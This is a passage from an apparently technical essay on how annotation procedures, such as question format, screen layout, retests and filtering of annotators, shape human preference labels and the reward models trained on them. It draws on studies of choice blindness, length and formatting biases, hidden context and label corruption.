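Choice blindness also complicates retests. In a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people's false beliefs about which face they had preferred carried over into their next choices. If annotators behave the same way, some of their consistency comes from following what they think they chose before. This may also affect a result in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed because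 the statements were presented as their own, just as people in choice blindness experiments defend answers they had rejected moments before.

### Where judgments are firm

Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgments to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and less stable on questions of value. In the three-day retest, people repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

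Better evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the decisions appeared twice in every session, mixed with dozens of others, and the researchers randomly swapped the patients' positions so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats. They then calculated the share of each person's choices that went to the patient that person chose more often. Choosing at random would give a little over 50%.

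In three of the six decisions, one patient had the stronger case on almost any view, and people made the same choice at least 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, participants chose between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and a patient who would gain 10 but had been waiting longer and cared for an elderly relative. Participants split 53% to 47%, but each person made their own usual choice 86% of the time. In the other two hard decisions, people made their usual choice 86% and 88% of the time.

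All six decisions are about moral values, so a moral subject does not by itself make judgments unstable. The closeness of the decision matters more. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often on decisions they found difficult and took longer to make. The nearly even split shows that people can disagree with one another while each holds a fairly steady view, so a developer who treated every contested item as noise would discard real preferences.

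These choices may be steadier than judgments of AI answers. Someone who settles on a rule such as "the most years of life wins" can apply it to a short list of facts every time. After 20 repeats, they may also remember the case. Annotators have no such rule for judging how frank an answer about a lung scan should be.

People can also be stable when they describe answers without judging which is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the first. That is a loose standard, since two random ratings would meet it 52% of the time, but the result is still well above chance. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, so a person can apply their own idea of similarity consistently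 even when others have a different one.

Limited evidence suggests that ratings of trivial content, such as greetings, can vary widely. This may not do much harm, because if two greetings are equally good, it hardly matters which one the reward model scores higher, as long as the ratings don't consistently follow some irrelevant feature.

### What a retest can reveal about the procedure

When a researcher repeats a question under the same procedure f, the probability of getting the same response twice is

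P² + (1 − P)², where P = s(u(A) − u(B) + d_f(A,B))

The result depends only on the sum inside the brackets, so a retest cannot separate people's preferences from the procedure's effect. Suppose people value A more than B by 0.6, but the procedure shifts their choices toward B by 2. The sum is −1.4, so they will choose B 80% of the time and repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time. People who value B more than A by 1.4 would produce the same data under a procedure that has no effect on their choices.

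A strong artifact can therefore make annotators more consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer would make the same choices on a retest, and so would someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. An artifact can also make choices inconsistent by cancelling out a real preference. If people prefer A but the procedure pushes them equally strongly toward B, they will choose at random and appear to have no preference, although another procedure would reveal one.

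Low agreement shows that the sum is close to zero, where a small shift has the greatest effect on the order. A shift of 0.5 toward B turns a 55% majority for A into a 43% minority, but only reduces a 95% majority to 92%. Items on which people often contradict themselves are therefore good candidates for comparing formats, even though the contradictions don't show that the format has any effect.

The rankings and slider ratings in PRISM-X give a rough idea of how that comparison might turn out. Kirk and colleagues found that the top-ranked conversation also had the highest rating in 68.8% of trials. Across all pairs of conversations, the reported correlation corresponds to about 79% agreement if there were no ties. The 79% is higher than the 68% from the three-day retest, even though the format changed. But the tasks differ too much to compare directly, and participants gave both responses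 in one sitting, so they could remember the first when they gave the second.

The limits of retests also matter when developers use them to set annotators' pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some items twice and basing their pay partly on how often their labels match. It assumes that a committed annotator will rarely change an answer. These checks would catch people who click at random. But a conscientious annotator who picks the better answer 80% of the time would fail about a third of them, while one who follows a simple cue such as length would fail none. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage annotators to rely on such cues, which would make the labels look more reliable but contain more of the artifact.

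## Does the reward model take over the effects of the labeling procedure?

A reward model can learn an effect of the labeling procedure only through the text. Suppose the procedure gives each answer a bonus, g_f, that depends on its wording, such as a larger bonus for a longer answer. The push d_f(A,B) is then the difference between the two bonuses, and

P(A over B under f) = s([u(A) + g_f(A)] − [u(B) + g_f(B)])

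The scores u + g_f fit these labels best, so the reward model learns the preference and the bonus as a single number.

Labelers' habit of favoring the left-hand answer does less harm if the developer randomizes the positions. Suppose people prefer A to B by 1 on the log-odds scale, and being on the left adds 1 to an answer's score. A then wins 88% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, or 69% overall, compared with 73% without the habit. The reward model will learn a gap of about 0.8 instead of 1, but it will still rank A first.

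Real labeling procedures probably have both kinds of effect. To find out how much of an effect reaches the trained model, researchers can label the same material under several procedures, train a model on each set of labels, and compare the models.

### Reward models trained on scores and on choices

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the second half of their study. They had too few human labels to train on, so they had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, score 24,600 single answers and make 46,500 choices between pairs of answers. They trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected one. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by scoring each one.

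When people chose between two answers, they preferred a random one of Alpaca's 64 answers to DaVinci-003's answer 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to that win rate.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on choices looks twice as good as training on scores if people judge the results by choosing, but no better if they judge by scoring. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement.

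These human judgments don't prove that the two reward models learned different things, because the choice-trained model might be better and the scores too coarse to show it. Scores had produced more ties than choices had in the earlier human labels. Since a tie counts as half a win for each side, extra ties would make any real difference between the reward models look smaller.

A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. It also addresses a flaw in the main comparison, where the two reward models differed in their training method as well as their labels. The score-trained model learned to reproduce each score, while the choice-trained model used the Bradley-Terry loss. Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into winners and losers, dropped the ties (57% of pairs), and trained on the rest with the same loss. They built the reward models for this experiment on RoBERTa-Large,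 a smaller language model, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the results. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

| Training labels | GPT-3.5 chose | GPT-3.5 scored |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Scores, reproduced directly | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Scores, converted to choices | 45.0% | 46.0% |

Here the order reverses, with the choice-trained model doing best when GPT-3.5 chooses and worst when it scores. Extra ties alone could not produce this reversal. Using the same loss for both kinds of label reduces the two differences from 3.4 and 5.7 points to 2.3 and 4.0. The loss therefore seems to explain about a third of the effect and the labels the rest, but this split is rough because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

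GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts in this experiment, so the results mainly show that GPT-3.5's format effects can persist after training. The human verdicts show the same pattern, but less clearly, and the study did not train any reward model on human labels.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that NVIDIA trained reward models on human scores and on human choices between answers, and found almost no difference in accuracy. The best score-trained model got 93.0% on RewardBench, a widely used test of answer pairs with an agreed better answer, and the best choice-trained model got 92.7%. But the annotators gave their scores and choices in the same sitting, and the two agreed closely, so there was little format effect to learn. Two models that are each wrong on 7% of pairs could also disagree with each other on as many as 14%, so similar accuracy doesn't show that they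 make the same judgments. When NVIDIA trained the score-trained model further on choices, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, which suggests that the two kinds of label were not quite interchangeable.

The label format made a larger difference in the painting study. Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model label paintings, then trained it on its own labels. The correlation between its rankings and the experts' was 0.504 before training, 0.557 after training on its scores, and 0.628 after training on its majority-vote choices. The comparison favors choices, because the expert reference takes its order mainly from choices and uses scores to set the scale.

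### Five screens for the same tweets

For human labels, the closest experiment concerns classifiers rather than reward models. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. The table shows how often people said yes under each design.

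| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D. All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E. All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

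In designs D and E, people said yes more often to whichever question they answered first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second batch.

They then trained a classifier on each design's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. If a classifier had learned the quirks of its own design, it should have been best at predicting new labels from that design. None of the five showed this advantage. The classifiers' predictions also agreed with one another more than the labels did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, hate-speech labels from different designs agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84.

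The majority view of three annotators is noisy, and a classifier trained on thousands of labels averages out much of that noise. Most of the disagreement between designs may therefore have been random error that training removed, which would be encouraging for reward models.

But averaging should leave any systematic difference in place and make it easier to see, and the results for offensive language fit this. Labels from design A agreed with those from the other four designs at 0.65 on average, while the other four agreed among themselves at 0.72. For the predictions of classifiers trained on these labels, the figures were 0.71 and 0.88. Agreement rose in both cases, but the gap between design A and the rest doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. Design A had also produced the fewest offensive-language labels, and its classifier may have kept that tendency while averaging out the noise.

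Both readings are uncertain because Kern and colleagues didn't collect two full sets of labels under the same design, so we don't know how closely two such sets, or two classifiers trained on them, would have agreed. The lack of a home advantage is also weaker evidence than it seems, since noisy test labels make small advantages hard to detect.

If a screen made every tweet seem more offensive by the same amount, these classifiers would label more tweets offensive, but a reward model would learn the same differences between tweets as before. The screen would affect a reward model only if it changed the judgment of some texts more than others, and the overall rates can't show whether it did.

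Kern and colleagues leave open whether any of the labeling designs is right. If each tweet has a true label, the effects of the design are errors, but if the designs are equally valid, classifiers trained on them learn slightly different concepts of offensiveness. Deciding between these two interpretations would require known correct labels, which the tweets don't have.

### When the right answer is known

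In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) told participants what to value by teaching them a driving game on a grid, with rules that set the reward for every move. Participants then compared short stretches of driving, and the researchers trained a reward function on their choices without giving the learning algorithm the rules. Because the rules defined the true reward, the researchers could check the learned reward against it.

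Even with a fixed reward function, people can reasonably compare two stretches of driving in more than one way. One way is by *partial return*, the total reward collected during each stretch. Another is by *regret*, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, taking the rest of the trip into account.

In the paper's example, each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1, and the destination is worth 50. Suppose two cars start five moves from the destination (the distances are invented). The first car spends three moves driving away and picks up two coins. The second drives three moves straight toward the destination and finds no coins.

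- Partial return: the first car has earned −3 + 2 = −1 and the second −3, so the first is ahead by 2.
- Regret: the best total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. The second car can still reach it, so its regret is 0. The first is now eight moves away and can reach at most −1 + 50 − 8 = 41, so its regret is 4.

Everyone in this example values coins, moves and the destination the same way. But on the logistic curve, people who go by partial return would choose the first car 88% of the time, while people who go by regret would choose the second 98% of the time.

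Training a reward model on these choices requires assuming one of the two rules, and most methods assume partial return. If people choose by regret and prefer the second car, a method that assumes partial return can wrongly infer that coins are bad, because both cars made three moves and only the rejected one collected coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices match the assumed rule. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed each stretch's partial return or regret. In another, with ten per group, they taught participants to calculate one of these quantities. In the last, with nine per group, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage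 choices based on regret.

Showing the numbers and teaching the calculation both clearly moved choices toward the intended rule. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for "immediate outcomes".

The changes in people's choices usually carried through to the learned reward. The researchers trained reward functions on many subsets of the choices and counted how often a driver following the learned reward came close to the best possible score. Displaying the numbers generally made near-best scores more common, as did both reworded questions. These comparisons rely on the pattern of results across dataset sizes, not on significance tests. The question experiment also had few participants, though its groups differed only in the wording of one question.

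By contrast, people taught to use partial return followed the rule more closely than the untaught group, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from partial returns. For example, the paired stretches had equal numbers of moves, so adding 2 points to every move would change none of the predicted choices. But each move would then earn a point instead of costing one, and the best strategy would be to keep driving and never arrive. A labeling procedure can therefore produce labels that fit the training method's assumptions without producing a good reward model.

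Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers wanted people to judge a stretch by its expected outcome, including any luck along the way, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The wording significantly shifted choices toward regret, which measures the quality of the decision without counting luck.

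Two other studies with a known reward help to interpret these results. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, showed five volunteers each stretch's total reward above the animation, for use when a pair was hard to judge. It reports that in some comparisons most of them still preferred the stretch with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect, which suggests they did not simply copy the numbers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a standard screen for judging pairs with one that let people explore and compare groups of behaviors. After the same amount of labeling time, the systems trained with the second screen earned an average true reward of 1,043, against 648 for the first. That gain may reflect more informative labels rather than less biased ones.

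The driving experiments show most clearly that changing the question can change people's choices and, through them, the learned reward. They are weaker evidence about ordinary AI answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between partial return and regret effectively disappears when people judge a single answer, and expect it to matter more for longer tasks. Their participants had also been told what to value, while an annotator reading about a lung scan has to decide that for herself.

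### Is a liking for long answers an artifact?

Length and text formatting are the most familiar features that reward models learn to favor. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 human votes from Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the length bias in its human choices as consistent but modest, and finds that length alone is a poor way to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Bansal and colleagues found no length bias among the short answers in their study.

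These differences may reflect a real preference. A longer answer often contains more information, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Arena's visitors were also judging answers to their own questions, so they had some reason to care which was more useful. But someone comparing two answers quickly may treat length as a sign of effort, or reward a tidy layout without checking the content.

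To tell whether the advantage of long answers reflects human preferences or the labeling procedure, we need to know whether it would change if people judged the same texts in another way. Two datasets labeled by GPT-4 provide suggestive evidence. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chose the better of two answers overall. For UltraFeedback, it rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. The table compares the winning answers with the losing ones.

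| Winners compared with losers | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 36% longer | 13% longer |
| Chance of bold text | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Chance of a list | 1.24 times | 1.24 times |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating specific qualities first may have weakened the bias. The figures for length and bold text fit this explanation, but those for lists don't. The two datasets also contain answers from different models, so the procedure may not have caused either difference. Having people judge the same answers under both procedures would provide much better evidence.

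Even if people do like long or formatted answers, a reward model can exaggerate this preference. Zhang and colleagues removed a given kind of formatting from answers that contained it and had several reward models score both versions. One Bradley-Terry reward model scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of 200 pairs. In its training data, 2.4% of the chosen answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones contained bold text.

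The 95.5% figure measures how consistently the reward model favored bold text, not how strongly. When two answers are otherwise identical, a lead of 0.01 counts as a win, the same as a lead of 3. A tiny bonus could decide nearly every such pair and hardly matter when one answer is clearly better. It could still matter in training, because adding bold text is easier for a language model than improving the content of its answers. Reward models can also learn such a bonus from very few labels. Adding list-favoring pairs equal to 0.14% of the training data raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 71.5%.

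In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated how a reward model comes to rely on response length. They used human labels from PRISM and from a second dataset of conversations. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair of responses was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. If the model gets a pair right only after training on it, the model has memorized that pair rather than learned a general rule that covers it.

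The reward models usually scored the longer or more complex answer higher when people had chosen it, even without training on that pair. But they often had to memorize the choice when people had preferred the simpler answer. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs included some where the winning answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. The models had in effect learned that longer is better and memorized individual exceptions, so on a new question they would tend to favor the long answer even where people wanted a short one.

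That failure is not an artifact of the labeling procedure, because the labels did record that people sometimes preferred the short answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real Arena votes to test for this problem. In every pair, the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that has learned only the general rule that people prefer longer answers will get these pairs wrong.

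Verhoeven and colleagues also found signs of how each dataset had been built. In PRISM, the reward models' accuracy depended heavily on which of 21 language models had written the answers. In the second dataset, the reward models did notably worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a later recruitment wave. No reward model saw the names of the language models or the recruitment records, but the text of the prompts and answers contained enough clues to both.

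A recruitment wave mostly changes who answers rather than how they are asked, so this is not direct evidence of a procedural artifact. It does show that a reward model can pick up a feature of data collection that is not in its input. The findings are also associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their estimates of performance on new pairs are imprecise because they held out each pair only five times.

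Removing the advantage of long answers altogether would be a mistake if it partly reflects a real preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, and finds that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias shifts training pressure onto others correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the bold-favoring reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, without specifically targeting formatting. The win rate of bold text had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but that of lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%.

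*One Bias After Another* proposes the more limited goal that length should not affect the score when two answers are equally correct. The researchers could test this on mathematics, because a model can stretch a correct solution to several hundred words without making it wrong. The lung-scan answers don't allow the same test. If the frank answer is longer because it tells the patient more, shortening it may remove the content the annotator liked. A researcher could instead keep both texts unchanged and have people judge them side by side, each on its own, and again after a conversation with their doctor. If the longer answer won only when the two were side by side, its advantage would depend on the procedure.

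## Do more annotators, more data or more formats cancel these effects?

A developer could respond to the previous sections by arguing that these effects average out. One label may depend on the annotator's mood, the layout of the screen and the format of the question, but a reward model learns from many thousands of labels, given by many people and sometimes in several formats. If each influence pushes some labels toward one answer and some toward the other, the influences should cancel and leave the preference. The model doesn't need several labels for each pair, because it combines evidence from similar pairs. Kern and colleagues trained tweet classifiers that agreed with one another more than their training labels did, which suggests that this averaging happens in practice.

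Adding annotators, data or formats cancels the influences that have no consistent connection with the text of the answers, but not the others.

### Errors that more labels remove

Suppose people value answer A more than answer B by 0.5, so that A wins 62% of the time when the labeling procedure has no effect of its own. The majority of five labels then favors A 72% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels favors it more than 99% of the time.

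Outright mistakes slow this down but don't change the result because, like the gambles, they move a majority toward 50% but not past it. If annotators click the wrong button at random on 10% of the labels, A still wins 60% of the time, and if they do so on 40%, A still wins 52% of the time.

If positions are randomized, more data solves the problem of annotators favoring the left-hand answer, because the habit then behaves like random error. If being on the left adds 1 to an answer's score, answer A wins 82% of the time on the left and 38% on the right, or 60% overall. A stays ahead however strong the habit is, but a stronger habit requires more data. Without any bias, about 70 labels are enough to put A's lead two standard errors above chance. If being on the left adds 4, A wins only 50.9% of the time, and the same test takes about 12,000 labels.

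Annotators' bias toward the left cancels out only if answer A appears on each side equally often. If A is on the left a quarter of the time, it wins 49% of the comparisons and falls behind. If a developer always showed the current model's answer on the left and the new model's on the right, the labels would reflect that bias.

Hiring more annotators reduces the error that comes from an unrepresentative group, which collecting more labels from the same people does not. Suppose a labeling interface that rushes people makes them favor confident answers by 0.5 on average, but the effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect among 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, would typically differ from 0.5 by 0.16, however many labels each of them gave. Among 1,000 annotators, it would typically differ by only 0.03, but the average bias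 of 0.5 would remain.

### What unlimited data recovers

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why that 0.5 stays. Let P be the share of labels that favor A under procedure f, and let D be the gap the reward model assigns, r(A) − r(B). With unlimited labels, the average loss on this pair is

L(D) = −P log s(D) − (1 − P) log(1 − s(D))

The slope of this curve is s(D) − P. The loss therefore falls as D rises until s(D) equals P, and increases after that, so its only minimum is where s(D) = P. The share P is itself s(u(A) − u(B) + d_f(A,B)), and s never gives the same value for two different inputs. At the minimum, then,

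r(A) − r(B) = u(A) − u(B) + d_f(A,B)

If the procedure gives each answer a bonus g_f that depends on its text, the scores r = u + g_f satisfy this equation for every pair at once, regardless of the number of labels. More labels bring the model's scores closer to u + g_f, but they don't remove the bonus.

As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons never fix the zero point of the scores. Here the ambiguity is much wider, because a researcher can add any function of the text to u and subtract it from g_f without changing the fit to the labels. The same labels fit equally well whether people love long answers or the screen makes long answers look good.

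More data can even make matters worse by increasing confidence in the wrong ranking. Suppose people value A over B by 0.5 in log-odds, but the labeling procedure pushes toward B by 1, so A wins 38% of the time. The majority of five labels still favors A 28% of the time, by chance. With 25 labels that probability falls to about 10%, and with 101 it is below 1%.

### Mixing two formats

Collecting labels in several formats seems more promising, because the bonus g_f may differ between them. In the best case, each format's bias is like a random draw from a distribution centered on zero. The average bias over K formats would then shrink as 1/√K, so four formats would halve it.

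The biases may not average to zero, though. Whether annotators compare, score or rank the two lung-scan answers, they do it within a few minutes, and none of them faces the consequences of the advice. If quick reading makes reassuring answers look better than they are, every format shares that bias, so combining formats doesn't remove it.

Even when two formats have opposite effects, the result depends on how many labels come from each. Contingent weighting is the theory that the way of asking changes how much each attribute counts. Suppose, for example, that annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and fluency 0.3 when choosing, but accuracy 0.4 and fluency 0.6 when scoring. These weights and the ratings below are invented.

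| | Accuracy | Fluency | Total when choosing | Total when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Choosing favors A by 0.9, and scoring favors B by 1.2. On the logistic curve, A wins 71% of the choices and 23% of the comparisons derived from scores. If a share m of the labels comes from choices, A's overall win rate is

0.71m + 0.23(1 − m)

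This reaches 50% when m is about 0.56. With a larger share of choices, the reward model ranks A first, and with a smaller share it ranks B first. In an equal mix, B gets 53% of the wins.

Developers may not choose the mix of formats deliberately. One ranking of nine answers produces 36 training pairs, while scores for two answers produce one. Discarding ties also changes the mix. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, 31% of the choices and 41% of the comparisons derived from scores were ties, so a developer who collected equal numbers of both and dropped the ties would train on 54% choices. In the invented example, that is about two thirds of the way from an equal mix to the point where the winner changes.

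A developer can choose the right mix only by already knowing how much weight people really give to accuracy, which the labels were supposed to measure. If that weight is w and the weight on fluency is 1 − w, A leads by 3w − 4(1 − w), or 7w − 4, so A is the better answer when w is above 0.57. The equal mix gets the order wrong if w is 0.6 and right if w is 0.5. If w is 0.8, no mix of the two formats can recover it, because both give accuracy too little weight.

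### A format is a hidden context

Pooling becomes less predictable with more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the criterion the annotator was applying. The labeling format also fits this definition if it is not given to the model.

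They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

A Borda count depends on which other answers are in the dataset. If the developer adds an answer C to the example, rated 9 for accuracy and 0 for fluency, and keeps the equal mix of formats, B still beats A directly, 53% to 47%. But A beats C in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in only 68%, because people asked to choose like C's accuracy better than B's. A's average win rate is then 61% and B's is 60%, so the reward model ranks A above B even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

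Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that a model trained on pooled data recovers the order of the answers' average values if the hidden context shifts each answer's value by an independent amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Random error can meet this condition, but a format that favors fluency cannot, because it raises the values of all the fluent answers together.

Without such a condition, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the average values. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so mentioning the grant lowers the response's value to each of them by 1 unit. If the information is worth 10 units to each of the other users, mentioning it has a positive average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8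 × 1 = 1.2. If it is worth 2 units, the average is −0.4. When everyone picks what they prefer, 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant in both cases. Pooling formats has the same problem, because it weights each format by its number of labels rather than by how much its annotators cared.

The study includes a test on real human labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. Annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into harmful behavior.

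| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lies between the other two on both measures. The instructions asked different questions on purpose, so the difference between the first two rows is not an artifact. But the table shows that a reward model trained on labels from two procedures, without a marker for which procedure produced each label, ends up with a compromise that the developer did not choose.

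Siththaranjan and colleagues then changed the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so that the range would be wide where labels from different contexts conflict. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the model had detected that something unrecorded was affecting the labels. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range instead of the middle, the preference for harmful answers on jailbreaks fell from 30.5% to 20.3% in that version and from 32.1% to 13.4% in another.

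This method could help a developer notice that formats conflict if the dataset contains more than one, but it cannot detect a bias that all the labels share. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored a fairly high 0.77, although its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Labels from a single format can look coherent because nothing in the data contradicts them.

### How much damage do wrong labels do?

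The theory assumes unlimited data, but Wu, who also ran the experiment with exchanged choices, tested the effect of label errors on models trained with an ordinary amount. Wu reversed some of the 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, both small by current standards.

Randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels did little visible harm. The smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy fell to chance with half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

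Wu presents the small loss of accuracy as a danger, because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the corruption. But the same result also suggests that more data can cancel random errors. Such errors should shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on the order.

Random error did some harm, however. As Wu reversed more labels, the smaller model relied more on length, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. A model trained with half the labels reversed still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39, though its scores were all close together. Those labels contained no preference for length, so the tendency must have come from the model or its training.

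The kind of pair mislabeled mattered more than the number of errors. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but this time only for the pairs whose two answers were closest in score. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models. The smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as after random reversals of half the labels (44%). Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences left the signal largely intact, with 23% disagreement.

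If this holds generally, it weakens the reply, because a procedure is most likely to change the winner where two answers are nearly tied. But the result is surprising, because in a simple logistic model, reversing the clearest pairs should do the most damage by teaching the model the opposite of its strongest evidence, while reversing near-ties should change little. Wu does not explain how the differences were measured, or whether a pair counted as close when the measure strongly contradicted the human label, and either detail could change what the experiment means. Reversing every close label is also a much larger change than a labeling format is likely to cause, since a format usually makes one answer somewhat more likely to win.

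Wu then tested the corrupted models on best-of-n selection. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the uncorrupted reward model scored that selection. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and vanished when half the labels were reversed. Yet every corrupted model's scores for its own selections kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

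The experiment treats the original labels as correct. The test pairs came from the same annotation project as the training pairs, and the model that graded the selected answers also learned from that project's labels. If the original procedure favored confident answers, for example, that bias would be in the training data, the test data and the grader, and accuracy would not fall.

### Does it help to remove inconsistent annotators?

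A developer could keep only the reliable annotators instead of adding more. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict about harm on 18.6% of the prompts.

The data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) suit the test well in one respect, because the same 100 people rated all 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (for example, a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). But Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Small shifts in the ratings change many verdicts in such a set, so the same filter would probably flip fewer verdicts on ordinary prompts.

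The 18.6% also seems to combine the effects of two different filters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called it harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The total is 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which nearly matches the 18.6%. Removing the less consistent annotators alone appears to have changed about 11% of the verdicts (17 of 150).

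The measure of inconsistency is a larger problem. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings and counted a low ratio as consistent. But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different ratings.

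The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the inconsistency ratio correlated at −0.65 with a person's average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The scale's upper limit of 100 could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people agree on the order of five prompts about self-harm and on how far apart the prompts are. The lenient person rates them 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. The strict person would rate each one 40 points higher, but because of the limit gives 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 200 for the lenient person and 34 for the strict one.

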